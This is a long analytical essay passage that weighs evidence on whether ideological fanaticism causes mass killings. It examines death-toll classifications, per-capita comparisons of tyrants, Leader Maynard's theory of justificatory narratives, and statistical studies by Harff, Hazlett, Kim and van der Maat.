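Althaus and co-authors classified the events while also arguing that fanaticism is dangerous. They admit that they are not historians and that many of their classifications are uncertain. They reply that the Second World War, Mao's China, Stalin's Soviet Union and the Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese civil war led by a self-proclaimed messiah, all clearly involved fanaticism and together killed over 100 million people. This is good support for the claim that fanaticism was involved, but assigning an event to fanatics attributes every death in it to them, including soldiers killed in battle and people who would have died in a war fought for territory alone.

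Some classifications also favor the theory. The Dungan Revolt of 1862–77, one of the ten largest events, counts as fanatical, although it began with local feuds between Muslim and Han Chinese. Leopold's Congo and the First World War count as non-fanatical, but the essay adds that colonial racism and fervent nationalism were at least partly to blame for them. The massacres of Indonesian communists in 1965–66 count as the work of fanatical anti-communists. A critic could classify some of these events differently. In Indonesia, for example, many of the killers were soldiers securing power for their general or villagers settling land disputes.

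The general finding has some independent support. Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, finds that all three factors are associated with atrocities since 1800, religion more strongly than ethnicity. In his model, however, the killers already want territory, and identity adds to that motive.

The death tolls are too uncertain to support a share as exact as 69 per cent, as other scholars' totals show. Leader Maynard puts deaths in mass killings since 1900 at between 80 and 200 million, while the economists Anderton and Brauer conservatively estimate about 100 million deaths in mass atrocities. Saucier and Akers (2018), in *Democidal Thinking*, count 167 to 188 million deaths from organised violence of all kinds in the twentieth century.

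*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* excludes accidental famines, which leaves out 25 to 30 million deaths in British India and about 30 million in Mao's Great Leap Forward. It includes the Ukrainian famine on the grounds that Stalin deliberately made it worse, which some historians dispute. If we add 27 million deaths for India as non-fanatical and 30 million for the Great Leap as fanatical, the total rises to 310 million and the fanatical share falls only from 69 to 66 per cent. If we count both famines as non-fanatical, the share falls to 56 per cent. Democracies account for less than 3 per cent of deaths in the original count, but would account for up to about 12 per cent if we treated Victorian Britain as a democracy and blamed it for the Indian famines.

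Althaus and co-authors defend the exclusion by saying that intentional deaths show what people want for its own sake. They argue that better technology should increasingly prevent famines and epidemics, so more of the remaining harm will be intentional. One reader objected that it was circular to select intentional killings and then find fanatics behind them. The reply was that people also kill intentionally for resources, strategy or personal glory, so the result could have been different.

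This reply deals with the charge of circularity but leaves a gap in the argument about motives. Al-Majid intended the deaths of Kurdish villagers as a means of ending a rebellion, which does not show that he or Saddam wanted Kurds dead for its own sake. Accidental deaths can also be evidence about a ruler. Mao did not want peasants to starve, but his indifference to evidence that they were starving is as relevant to how he would have used better technology as his hatred of landlords is.

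The share of deaths attributed to fanaticism also depends on the start date. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, mostly before 1800, and the main motive was profit. White, in *The Great Big Book of Horrible Things*, attributes about 40 million deaths each to Genghis Khan's conquests and Mao's rule, though the world had far fewer people in Genghis Khan's time. An earlier start would probably lower the fanatical share, but the share would not necessarily collapse, because the count would also include the Crusades and Europe's wars of religion.

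A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cited the Mongols and Western colonialism to argue that the biggest atrocities came from an imbalance of power, because the stronger side could take what it wanted whatever it believed. Althaus replied that extreme imbalance tends to reduce war, since the weaker side submits, and pointed to the relatively peaceful years of American dominance after 1990. He may be right about wars, but once the Congolese had largely submitted to Leopold, his agents could work them to death.

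### Deaths per head

Total deaths make rulers of small countries look less deadly. Stalin ruled more than five hundred times as many people as Macías, and had the railways, files and police to reach them. Dividing deaths by population and years in power gives a fairer comparison. If Macías killed 20,000 of 300,000 people, he killed 66.7 per thousand, or 6.2 per thousand for each of his 10.8 years in power. If he killed 80,000, the annual rate was 24.7 per thousand.

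| Ruler | Deaths, low to high | Population used | Years | Deaths per thousand people per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin | 3 million to 20 million | 170 million | 24 | 0.7 to 4.9 |
| Pol Pot | 740,000 to 2.2 million | 7.8 million | 3.7 | 25.6 to 76.2 |
| Amin | 80,000 to 500,000 | 11 million | 8.2 | 0.9 to 5.5 |
| Macías | 20,000 to 80,000 | 300,000 | 10.8 | 6.2 to 24.7 |

Stalin's low figure covers recorded executions and deaths in camps and deportations, and the high one is an older estimate that includes famine. The populations are rough averages, except those for Cambodia and Equatorial Guinea, which date from about when each ruler took power.

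Stalin caused the most deaths in total, followed by Pol Pot, Amin and Macías. In deaths per year relative to population, Pol Pot ranks first and Macías second, with Amin and Stalin roughly level at the bottom. The size of Pol Pot's lead over Macías depends on the estimates used, since the lowest figure for Cambodia is barely above the highest for Equatorial Guinea. By the same calculation, 250,000 deaths in Iraq over 25 years, in a population that averaged about 18 million, come to about 0.6 deaths per 1,000 people per year.

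The ranking changes again if we don't divide by years in power. Stalin's victims then make up 1.8 to 11.8 per cent of the population, compared with 0.7 to 4.5 per cent for Amin's. Averaging over a long reign also hides its worst years. The famine of 1932 and 1933 killed between 5.5 and 8 million of some 160 million Soviet citizens, or 17 to 25 per thousand a year, which is about as high as the upper estimate for Macías.

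These rates are weak evidence by themselves. An error of 20,000 deaths would barely change the Soviet figures but would double the low estimate for Equatorial Guinea. Macías is also in the table because he was exceptional. Dozens of small countries have had dictators in the past century, and most killed far fewer people, so choosing the worst one makes tyranny without doctrine look deadlier than it usually is. Choosing Pol Pot likewise exaggerates how deadly communist rule usually is. Still, Macías's rule shows that a ruler with almost no doctrine could kill people in a small, poor state at a rate close to that of the worst ideological regimes.

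No tyrant without a doctrine has killed on a comparable scale in a large modern state. One explanation is luck, since few men like Macías have governed one. Another is that doctrine helps build the organizations that carry out the killing. Lenin, Mao and Hitler attracted members who worked for the cause for years before there were jobs to hand out, and who later staffed the police and ran the camps. Amin had to rely on soldiers who expected loot. If doctrine creates the capacity to kill, adjusting for the size and strength of the state removes part of its effect, and the per-head comparison makes ideology look less dangerous than it is.

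### What deaths leave out

Althaus and co-authors count deaths because they are easier to measure than other harms, but they cite North Korea as a country where the death toll understates the harm. They write that its government has killed "only" a few hundred thousand people in recent decades, but that nearly half of its 26 million inhabitants are malnourished and its prison camps use torture and forced labour.

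Death tolls don't measure suffering, which matters especially for judging sadism. A death toll counts a man shot on the day of his arrest the same as a man tortured for a year before he died, and it leaves out anyone who survived torture. A ruler who wants suffering may prefer to keep his victims alive. Comparing deaths therefore tends to make sadists look less harmful than fanatics who kill quickly, even if both cause the same amount of pain.

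Terror also affects people the regime doesn't kill. Perhaps 100,000 people fled Equatorial Guinea under Macías, more than the highest estimate of the number he killed. In 1972 Amin gave Uganda's Asians ninety days to leave, and at least 50,000 did, most of them losing their homes and businesses. Few of them died, so the expulsion adds little to any estimate of his death toll.

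## Is ideology a cause of mass killing or a justification for it?

Regimes that kill civilians nearly always give reasons for it. Political scientists disagree about whether those reasons help cause the killing or only excuse it.

### Four explanations

The traditional view is that people kill for extraordinary goals, such as a classless society or a racially pure nation, and out of hatred for whoever seems to stand in the way. Arendt was an early proponent of this view, and Goldhagen took it furthest when he treated German antisemitism as a sufficient motive for the Holocaust.

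Rationalists think leaders kill civilians when it helps them win a war, keep power or take land, whatever their beliefs. In *Final Solutions* (2004), Benjamin Valentino, an American political scientist, describes mass killing as a policy that a small group of leaders chooses to achieve its goals. A government that cannot find guerrillas hiding among villagers, for example, may destroy the villages that feed them. Valentino is only partly a rationalist, because he accepts that the goals can be ideological. A communist leader who wants to collectivise farms may kill the peasants who resist. Valentino thinks the wider public matters little, since leaders need only a modest number of willing killers and a passive population.

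Alexander Downes gives ideology a smaller role in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008). He argues that governments attack civilians when they are desperate to win a long war of attrition, or when they want territory without the people who live there. Democracies do it too, because their voters want to win and to lose few soldiers. During the Boer War of 1899–1902, the British burned farms in South Africa and moved the families into camps, where tens of thousands died of disease.

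Situationists study lower-ranking perpetrators and argue that orders, peer pressure and routine can make almost anyone kill. Their best-known evidence is Milgram's experiment and Browning's account of Battalion 101. The American political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted killers in Rwandan prisons for *The Order of Genocide* (2006). Most described pressure from other Hutu and fear of the advancing rebels, and few described an old hatred of Tutsi. Rationalists and situationists can both be right, since they mostly explain the actions of different people.

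Leader Maynard rejects the traditional view but still considers ideology essential. He argues that the people who organise mass killing are usually "hardliners" on security. Like most governments, they want to protect the state and defeat its enemies, but they have come to see civilians as legitimate targets. In King's College London's *New book examines the factors that drive people to commit atrocity* (2022), he says such ideologies rest on radical versions of familiar ideas about self-defence, punishment and duty.

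The Wilson Quarterly review *Final Solutions* makes a related objection to Valentino. The Nazis planned the death camps rationally, but that does not explain why they wanted a Europe without Jews. Killing was also not always a last resort. The Ottoman government deported Armenians into the Syrian desert to kill them, and Hutu extremists let no Tutsi escape. Valentino can answer the first point, because his theory allows leaders to have ideological ends. The second is more damaging, because a government that only wanted a group gone would have let its members flee.

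### Six ideas that make killing look justified

Leader Maynard identifies six ideas that recur in justificatory narratives, the accounts that make killing civilians look necessary, deserved or dutiful. Three concern the victims, whom hardliners portray as dangerous, guilty and alien. *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Leader Maynard, 2014) gives examples of each.

A Rwandan army memorandum from before the genocide defined the enemy as extremist Tutsi "inside or outside the country" who wanted to retake power by any means. The definition named only extremists, but it encouraged officials to treat Tutsi neighbours as part of the rebel army. The belief that victims were guilty appears in the testimony of a former Nazi police battalion member, who said he had believed "that all Jews were criminals" and had caused Germany's decline. It had not occurred to him to evade an order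 to kill them. General Lothar von Trotha, who commanded the German campaign against the Herero in what is now Namibia, denied having anything in common with his victims and declared that "no war may be conducted humanely against nonhumans". Leader Maynard first called this idea dehumanisation. He later widened it to include killers who accept that their victims are human but deny that they belong to the same community.

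The other three ideas concern the killers and their situation. One is that killing is brave and dutiful. Bolsheviks in the Soviet Union were told to act "without whimpering" and to throw their "bourgeois humanitarianism" out of the window, so anyone who felt pity had reason to be ashamed of it.

Another justification is that killing will bring great benefits later. Arthur Harris, who commanded Britain's bombers, wrote that attacks on cities were justified "in so far as they tend to shorten the war". This can be a sound argument, but people who use it often treat an uncertain benefit as guaranteed. Suppose a commander thinks that killing 10,000 people in a city will save 100,000 lives. If the chance of success is only 5 per cent, the expected saving is 5,000 lives, half the number killed.

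The sixth idea is that there is no alternative. A person who sees no other way to survive can accept mass killing without hating anyone. In November 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through", and that the only defence was to kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy did. He was warning Parliament how terrible the next war would be, and did not want to fight it.

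Most of these ideas are claims about facts, and people depend on others for nearly everything they know about national security. In 2017 the army of Myanmar drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya Muslims out of the country. Leader Maynard cites a local administrator there who said that Muslims were violent and unwelcome in his village. The man had never met a Muslim and thanked Facebook for giving him "true information". Someone like him can support an expulsion without having unusual values if he believes what he reads.

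### Being moved by an ideology without believing it

Traditional scholars and their critics both tend to look for true believers among the killers. Leader Maynard thinks the critics are wrong to conclude that ideology did not matter when they find conformists and careerists instead, because an ideology can influence people who do not believe in it. Once it has shaped a society's institutions and norms, people who doubt it still have to act as if they agreed.

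In Shizhu county during China's famine, an official who thought class struggle was nonsense still had a strong reason to beat peasants, because refusing would have marked him as a rightist. He acted out of fear, but party doctrine determined what he had to do to look loyal, whereas a frightened clerk in an ordinary tax office tries to please his superiors by collecting taxes.

The situationists' appeal to conformity can explain why a person does what everyone around him is doing, but not why the group is doing that rather than something else. An ideology can also help a regime without persuading many people. Citizens are less likely to organise against the killing if official claims leave them confused about who is dangerous and who is lying.

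Distinguishing between believing an ideology and being moved by it makes the theory harder to test, however. If killers' belief is evidence that ideology matters, and their disbelief is compatible with it too, nothing we learn about their convictions can count against the theory, so the evidence has to come from comparing cases. It would count against the theory if mass killing were common where neither leaders nor institutions had adopted hardline ideas, or if hardliners in power rarely killed during crises.

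### Testing the theory on four campaigns

Leader Maynard tests his theory on Stalinist repression from 1930 to 1938, the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities, the massacres in Guatemala between 1978 and 1983, and the Rwandan genocide of 1994. He chose such different campaigns because a pattern found in all of them probably appears elsewhere. The Soviet case is an easy test of the claim that ideology matters, but a hard test of the claim that it works mainly through security, because Stalin also wanted to transform society. The reverse is true of the Allied bombing and the Guatemalan massacres, because most scholars regard them as strategic.

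Leader Maynard argues that the Soviet regime killed mainly to protect itself from enemies it believed were real. This fits Order 00447 and Stalin's fear of a fifth column. But security and revolution are hard to separate in this case, because the state Stalin wanted to protect existed to carry out the revolution. The theory is also of little help in explaining Mao's famine, because Leader Maynard studies violence that targets civilians, and most of the famine's victims were not targets. The extraordinary goals of the Great Leap Forward caused much of the damage there. His conclusion that such goals matter less than security therefore applies to massacres and executions, but not to all the deaths a doctrine can cause.

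In his doctoral thesis, *Ideologies and Mass Violence*, Leader Maynard (2014) traces the ideas behind the Allied bombing to the First World War. Hugh Trenchard, who became Britain's first post-war Chief of Air Staff, claimed that the effect of bombing on morale outweighed the material damage by 20 to 1. He had no scientific basis for the number, but it became part of British air training and planning, and American officers repeated it. The military writer J. F. C. Fuller predicted that bombing would turn London into a "vast raving Bedlam" and could win a war in forty-eight hours. Supporters of bombing ignored evidence that civilians had held up well under earlier attacks. As late as April 1940, Trenchard thought bombers would probably have ended the war already if Britain had used them as he wanted.

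Downes can explain the timing better. British leaders had believed in bombing for twenty years, yet at the start of the war they mostly spared civilians. They began attacking whole cities after France had fallen and raids on specific military targets had brought heavy losses and achieved little. Trenchard's doctrine explains why they expected bombing cities to work, and why commanders kept predicting that enemy morale was about to collapse. The doctrine would explain less if the bombing did help to win the war. Leader Maynard considers it ineffective, but the economic historian Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that raids on the Ruhr in 1943 halted the growth of German arms production.

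Many Americans also hated the Japanese. In wartime surveys, 42 per cent of infantrymen in the Pacific wanted to "wipe out" the whole Japanese nation, and the proportion was higher among veterans in Europe. After the atomic bombings, 23 per cent of the American public regretted that the United States had not dropped more. But the killing stopped when Japan surrendered, because American leaders had wanted victory, not extermination. This supports Valentino's view that leaders' aims matter more than popular hatred.

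Guatemala's army was fighting left-wing guerrillas, and it massacred Maya villagers whom it regarded as their supporters. Leader Maynard points out that massacres in the 1970s drove many Maya to join the guerrillas, so they were a poor strategy. But the much larger massacres of 1981 to 1983 broke the guerrillas' hold on the highlands, which weakens his point as evidence for ideology. It is still hard to explain by strategy alone why soldiers killed small children. A United Nations-backed truth commission concluded in 1999 that the army had treated Maya communities as natural allies of the guerrillas, partly out of racism. It also found that the state had deliberately exaggerated the guerrillas' strength, which suggests that some leaders knew they were using a pretext.

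Rwanda falls between the strategic cases and the Soviet one. The Hutu-led government faced a real threat from a mostly Tutsi rebel army that had invaded in 1990. But the genocide killed at least half a million people, most of whom had nothing to do with the rebels, and it did not stop the rebels from taking the capital within three months. Straus's interviews show how fear and local pressure drew ordinary men into the killing, but they cannot explain why the organisers responded to a rebel advance by killing Tutsi children far from the front.

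The British bombing of Germany shows that mass killing does not require fanaticism. Trenchard had something like a fanatic's certainty about air power, but British leaders did not want to destroy the Germans as a people, and they answered to voters. In a 2023 review in *International Affairs*, Thomas Peak accepted that Leader Maynard had shown that hardline security politics can prevail without a totalitarian or hate-centred ideology. This is compatible with the large share of deaths that Althaus and co-authors attribute to fanatics, because fanaticism may still be enough to cause some atrocities when fanatics control a capable state, and it may make the worst ones more likely.

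### African crises with and without genocide

All four of Leader Maynard's main cases ended in mass killing, so they cannot show how often hardline ideas or crises do not lead to it. In *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), Straus compares Rwanda and Sudan, where genocide occurred, with Mali, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal, where it did not. All five had armed conflicts in which the government could have decided to treat an entire ethnic or regional group as the enemy.

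Straus attributes the different outcomes partly to founding narratives, the stories that early leaders told about who the country belonged to. Rwanda's first presidents presented the state as the achievement of a revolution by the Hutu majority against Tutsi rule. Sudan's rulers defined their country as Arab and Muslim, although many citizens were not Arabs. In Côte d'Ivoire, President Félix Houphouët-Boigny had promoted dialogue between ethnic groups and welcomed immigrants. Leaders in Mali and Senegal also described their nations as made up of several peoples. When war came, a Rwandan extremist could present killing Tutsi as defence of the nation, while a Malian officer who wanted to destroy the Tuareg, a northern minority, had to argue against the official account of the nation.

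Staniland, reviewing Straus's *Making and Unmaking Nations*, emphasises that Straus does not rely on ideology alone to explain genocide. In Straus's account, an exclusionary founding narrative leads to genocide only when the situation also gives leaders reasons to escalate. Staniland adds that many earlier theories predict far more genocides than have happened, because scholars rarely studied crises that did not end in genocide.

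Differences in the threat could explain part of the contrast. Senegal's rebels fought in one southern region and never came close to taking the capital, whereas Rwanda's rebels were winning. Côte d'Ivoire is the best comparison, because rebels held the northern half of the country after 2002. Politicians had also spent the 1990s questioning whether many northerners were true Ivorians, so the country had a recent exclusionary ideology as well as an older inclusive one. Both sides committed massacres, but there was no genocide. Straus thinks the older narrative and the economy's dependence on cocoa exports both helped to restrain the government. With only five countries, he cannot easily separate these influences. If genocide had occurred in Côte d'Ivoire, a historian could have blamed the politics of the 1990s just as plausibly.

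### Telling a pretext from a cause

Sceptics say that leaders decide to kill for other reasons and then find an ideology to excuse it. One way to check is to see whether the ideology came before the decision. Trenchard's doctrine could not have been invented to excuse bombing German cities in the 1940s, because airmen had already believed it for two decades. An idea that appears only after the killing has begun is more likely to be a pretext, although leaders can also pick an old idea that suits them.

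Comparing governments with similar incentives also helps separate cause from justification. In 1915 the Ottoman government feared that Armenians would side with Russia. Leader Maynard notes that other European empires had similar worries about their minorities but did not try to annihilate them. If fear of disloyalty were the whole explanation, these empires should all have behaved more alike. The choice of victims can also be evidence, since a leader who uses ideology only as an excuse should spare useful members of the hated group.

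Ideology can be necessary for mass killing even when it is only a pretext. A dictator who believes none of his own propaganda still needs thousands of people to arrest, guard and shoot his victims. If they can't see the victims as enemies, they may refuse, as soldiers in Iran did in 1979. The historian Quentin Skinner argued in 1974 that even an insincere politician can do only what he can justify in terms his audience accepts. Guatemala's leaders may have knowingly exaggerated the guerrilla threat, but a soldier could still have killed because he believed them.

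Rationalisations made after a killing can also help cause later killings. Leader Maynard points out that most atrocities are long campaigns in which the same people kill repeatedly. A policeman who shoots a family on Monday and tells himself that night that they were criminals will probably find it easier to shoot another on Tuesday. Without an excuse, he might ask for a transfer.

Sceptics have a better argument when they say that war and economic collapse produce extreme ideologies. If so, ideology would still be a step between crisis and killing, but discrediting one doctrine would achieve little because the next crisis would produce another. Leader Maynard agrees that crises radicalise people, but he thinks the result depends on how much support hardline ideas already had. Straus's comparison supports this view, since similar crises did not make every government equally extreme.

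Leader Maynard goes further and claims that mass killing always requires some ideological justification. The other causes, such as a civil war or the threat of a coup, can vary, but a hardline ideology has to be present each time. Tyrants without a doctrine challenge this claim. Macías falls outside the theory, because Leader Maynard counts only campaigns that kill at least about 10,000 civilians a year, and even the highest estimate for Equatorial Guinea works out at about 7,400. Most estimates put Amin above the threshold. His soldiers did treat the Acholi and Langi as a threat, which is one of the six ideas, but Amin could have feared Obote's old supporters in the army without having any worldview. If such a fear counts as ideology, the claim that mass killing always requires one is nearly true by definition.

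## Statistical evidence on leaders, ideology and mass killing

Straus compared crises with and without genocide in five countries. Other political scientists have compared nearly all the world's countries over several decades, including the many that had no mass killing.

### How the studies work

Most of these studies use a table in which each row is one country in one year, such as Uganda in 1971. The columns record the country's income, wars, form of government and similar factors. Another column records whether a genocide or politicide (the mass killing of people for their political position or opposition) began that year. Researchers usually drop years in which a killing was already under way, because they want to know what starts one. They then estimate how much each factor changes the odds that a killing begins when the other factors stay the same.

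The main difficulty is the small number of mass killings. *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (Kim 2016) covers 6,417 country-years but only 41 onsets. When Kim added control variables, missing data removed 9 per cent of the country-years but 22 per cent of the onsets (9 of 41). With so few events, a handful of missing or reclassified cases can change a result, and researchers cannot generate more cases as they could in an experiment.

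Kim took his cases from a list begun by the political scientist Barbara Harff. The version in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff 2003) has 37 genocides and politicides since 1955, so it excludes the Holocaust and Stalin's terror. It includes the Cultural Revolution and the Khmer Rouge, but not the famine of the Great Leap Forward, because Harff counts only intentional destruction of a group. The outcome is also recorded only as yes or no, so Cambodia counts the same as a campaign in Burma in 1978 that killed about 5,000 people. These studies can therefore help explain why mass killings begin, but not why a few of them grew so large.

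The economist Anke Hoeffler reviewed this research in *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (2016) and called its findings correlates, not causes. In her review, civil war is one of the most reliable predictors, which is unsurprising, since about 93 per cent of mass atrocities since 1900 took place during one. The evidence on poverty and trade is mixed. Her table summarises nine studies and lists ideology as a finding only for Harff's.

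### Harff's model

The CIA commissioned Harff's study in 1998 after President Clinton asked for ways to predict genocide. Almost every genocide on her list happened during or just after an internal war or the collapse of a regime, so she compared countries in such crises with each other rather than with stable countries. Of 126 crises that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 led to genocide or politicide.

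Harff found six factors that helped distinguish the 35 cases from the other 91: a history of political upheaval, an earlier genocide, autocracy, a ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority, little foreign trade, and an exclusionary ideology. She defined an exclusionary ideology as a belief system with some overriding purpose that justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. This is broader than fanaticism, since she included strict Marxist-Leninist governments, states under rigid Islamic law, fiercely anti-communist military regimes, believers in ethnic superiority, and secular nationalists who kept religious movements out of politics. East Germany, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia all met the definition at some point.

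The odds of genocide were 2.55 times as high in countries whose rulers had an exclusionary ideology as in other countries. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a crisis had a 20 per cent chance of ending in genocide without such an ideology, it would have about a 39 per cent chance with one. The estimate was not very secure, because a result this strong would turn up about 7 per cent of the time even if ideology made no difference, and most researchers want that figure below 5.

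Harff reported that her model classified 74 per cent of cases correctly, only slightly more than the 72 per cent that someone would have got right by predicting that no crisis would lead to genocide. That prediction would have missed all 35 genocides. Harff's model identified 26 of them, but it also predicted genocide in 25 crises where none occurred. She tested the model on the same cases she had used to fit it, which tends to overstate a model's accuracy.

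One of the nine genocides it missed was Idi Amin's in Uganda. The data exclude Macías's killings in Equatorial Guinea because the country had fewer than 500,000 people. Leaving out one of the clearest examples of mass killing without a doctrine probably makes ideology look more important than it is, but only slightly, because it is a single case.

### Hazlett's correction

In *New Lessons Learned?* (2011), the political scientist Chad Hazlett found a more serious problem. Harff had measured the six factors in the year before the genocide if a crisis led to one, and around the start of the crisis if it did not. Nobody could use such a model to forecast genocide, because choosing the right year requires knowing when the genocide will happen.

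Hazlett measured the six factors again as they stood in the year before each crisis began. Two of them, earlier genocide and a minority elite, no longer predicted genocide. Ideology became a stronger predictor, with its odds ratio rising from 2.55 to about 3.7, and was now statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. These ideologies were in place before the crises, so they were not pretexts invented afterwards.

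Hazlett also built his own model on the assumption that governments use genocide as a strategy against dangerous challengers. It included whether the crisis began with a war, how strong the state was and how far anyone could restrain the ruler. This was a fair test of whether strategic incentives made ideology redundant, and ideology still helped predict genocide. But the odds ratios for ideology in two versions of the model work out at about 18 and 55, which are too large to take literally. One version has nine predictors and only 33 genocides, so it could easily have fitted chance patterns in the data. Hazlett reports that his model also did better on newer cases, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

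### Kim's revolutionary leaders

Kim studied individual leaders, using a dataset by the political scientist Jeff Colgan. Colgan counts leaders as revolutionary if they came to power irregularly, through armed force or mass demonstrations, and their governments made dramatic changes in at least three of seven areas, such as property ownership, the official ideology or the relation between state and religion. Only the people who led the revolution count, so Lenin and Stalin are included, but Khrushchev, who fought in the Red Army as a young man, is not. Most officers who seize power in a coup are also excluded, because they replace the government without remaking society.

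Kim expected revolutionaries to kill more for several reasons. They tend to be committed to transforming society and to see opponents as obstacles. Cautious people seldom start revolutions, so those who win one are usually willing to take risks, and many have learned from experience that violence works. They also often command a disciplined party and army, built during years of fighting, that will obey an order to massacre civilians when other soldiers might refuse.

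Kim's data cover 162 countries from 1955 to 2004. Eighty-five revolutionary leaders account for 13 per cent of the country-years and 17 of the 41 onsets of mass killing. (Kim gives 18 in his text, but his appendix and his percentage agree on 17.) He controlled for civil and international war, income, the level of democracy, recent political instability, ethnic diversity, the end of the Cold War, and the time since the country's last mass killing. He also separated out leaders who had seized power without a revolution, and found that revolutionaries, but not these leaders, were significantly more likely to start a mass killing than leaders who took office by regular means.

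Kim turned his estimates into the chance that a mass killing would begin in a given year:

| Factor | Risk without it | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary leader | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Civil conflict in the previous year | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| International conflict in the previous year | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Revolutionary leader, counting only years of state failure | 2.8% | 6.8% |

Having a revolutionary in charge thus mattered almost as much as a civil war, but the uncertainty is large. The odds ratio behind the first row is about 4.3, and its standard error gives a plausible range of 1.8 to 10.

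The result held when Kim used statistical methods designed for rare events, filled in the missing data, left out democracies, and compared revolutionary leaders only with leaders of similar countries. He also ran all 2,048 possible combinations of his control variables, and revolutionary leaders had a significantly higher risk in every one. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on a convenient choice of method, but a factor he did not measure could still explain it.

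Revolutionary leaders still had a higher risk of starting a mass killing after ten to twenty-five years in power, when most had already defeated their first opponents. This suggests that the chaos of revolution alone does not explain the killing. Mao, for example, began the Cultural Revolution after almost seventeen years in office.

### Belief or temperament?

Kim's data cannot show which quality of revolutionary leaders makes them dangerous. Pol Pot, for example, is coded only as a revolutionary leader, which combines his communism, his willingness to take risks, his experience of civil war and the party he commanded. To separate these, Kim would have needed leaders who had some of them without the others, such as committed ideologues who avoided risk, but timid people rarely win revolutions. He acknowledges that he cannot determine how much of the link with mass killing is due to ideological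 ambition and how much to attitudes towards risk and violence.

Kim also separated revolutionary leaders by ideology. About half held an exclusionary ideology by Harff's definition, and their odds of starting a mass killing were about 7.5 times those of regular leaders. For the other revolutionaries, the odds ratio was about 1.8, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. If boldness and experience of violence were enough, both groups should have been similarly dangerous. Leaders of violent revolutions appeared more dangerous than leaders of peaceful ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

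This is probably the best statistical evidence that doctrine matters, but temperament could still explain part of the gap if callous or reckless men are drawn to such doctrines. The measure also records a government's official doctrine, whether or not the leader believed it. The people who labelled the doctrines, including the independent coders who repeated Harff's work, knew which governments had committed massacres, and this could have influenced their labels.

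The temperament in Kim's theory is a willingness to gamble, which is distinct from sadism and closer to the boldness found in psychopaths. A leader could have plenty of it without wanting anyone to suffer.

### How a large relative risk can still be a small risk

Kim estimates that a revolutionary leader is more than four times as likely as another leader to start a mass killing, but the risk is still only 1.3 per cent a year. If that risk stayed the same for ten years, his chance of starting one within the decade would be about 12 per cent (1 − 0.987¹⁰), compared with 3 per cent for another leader.

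Most mass killings begin under leaders who are not revolutionaries, because such leaders are far more common. Suppose we observe 10,000 country-years, 1,300 of them under revolutionary leaders. At 1.3 per cent a year, we would expect 17 mass killings to begin under revolutionaries. At 0.3 per cent a year, we would expect 26 in the other 8,700 country-years. Keeping every revolutionary out of office would prevent fewer than half of the onsets, and nearly all the people excluded would not have started a mass killing in any given year.

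Harff's results are similarly easy to misread. She estimated a 90 per cent chance of genocide for a country in crisis with all six risk factors, but Hazlett points out that this cannot be a yearly risk. Genocide began in 28 per cent of the crises in Harff's data, but it followed fewer than 3.5 per cent of the years countries spent in crisis. Someone who treated her figures as forecasts for the coming year would predict about eight times too many genocides.

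### Personal rule and rivals

If a ruler's character matters, it should matter most where nobody can stop him. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, measured how far power in each dictatorship was concentrated in the leader's hands, and conclude that repression increases with that concentration. Earlier work summarised by Gates and Aydin (2008), in *From Repression to Genocide*, found that mass killing was less likely where institutions limited the executive. Letting more people take part in politics without such limits made the government more likely to attack civilians.

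Personal rule could increase repression in several ways. It may free a cruel man to do what he always wanted, or cruel men may be better at seizing power from their colleagues. A dictator who is not unusually cruel may also repress more because taking his colleagues' share of power has made them his enemies. The studies do not measure character, so they cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations. Repression is also a wider category than mass killing, since a dictator can jail and torture thousands without trying to destroy a group.

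Fear of colleagues can make a dictator violent even before he has full control. Many dictators give potential rivals jobs in a ruling party or legislature to keep them loyal. In *A Dictator's Toolkit*, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor (2014) argue that this reduces the need for broad restrictions on the public but puts rivals in a position to plot. The dictator then has more reason to harm particular people.

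In *Genocidal Consolidation* (2020), the political scientist Eelco van der Maat extends this reasoning to genocide. War against guerrillas explains many massacres, but in about 40 per cent of the episodes he studied, governments killed people in areas they already controlled securely. Many of these governments were purging their own elites at the same time. This is puzzling, because a purge may provoke a coup and a massacre may provoke a rebellion or an invasion, and a prudent ruler would not want to risk both at once. Van der Maat argues that rulers use the massacre to win their power struggle with rival elites.

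He illustrates the process with Rwanda. Hutu extremists faced moderate Hutu rivals who had supporters in local government and the army. They raised militias from poor young men, who could profit by robbing Tutsi, and set them on Tutsi civilians. Each local official then had to help the killers or resist them. Those who resisted revealed themselves as opponents, and militias from neighbouring districts could drive them out or kill them. Others who might have fought for the moderates in an open coup kept quiet because nobody was attacking them directly. Within two weeks the extremists controlled every region the government held.

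Van der Maat finds, using his own data on purges and mass violence from 1950 to 2004, that this kind of violence is closely connected with dictators consolidating their power. He thinks ideology cannot explain the timing. A ruler who wanted to exterminate a group because of his beliefs, but also wanted to survive, would have reason to deal with his rivals first and start killing once he was safe. Ideology also leaves a ruler many options. Pol Pot took especially large amounts of rice from Cambodia's Northwest, a region associated with his rivals, but communism did not require him to starve that region in particular.

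This is a good argument about timing, but it fits some of the worst regimes less well. Van der Maat expects a ruler to turn on his rivals only after the massacre has weakened them, but in the Soviet Union the purge of party officials came before the mass operations of 1937. Hitler had no serious rival when the Holocaust began. A fanatic may also be unable to separate the threat from rivals from the threat from ideological enemies. Stalin and Pol Pot seem to have believed that their rivals were working with the enemies named in their doctrine, and so to have seen purging the party and killing class enemies as the same task. Van der Maat accepts that ideology gives the militias a moral excuse and a set of targets.

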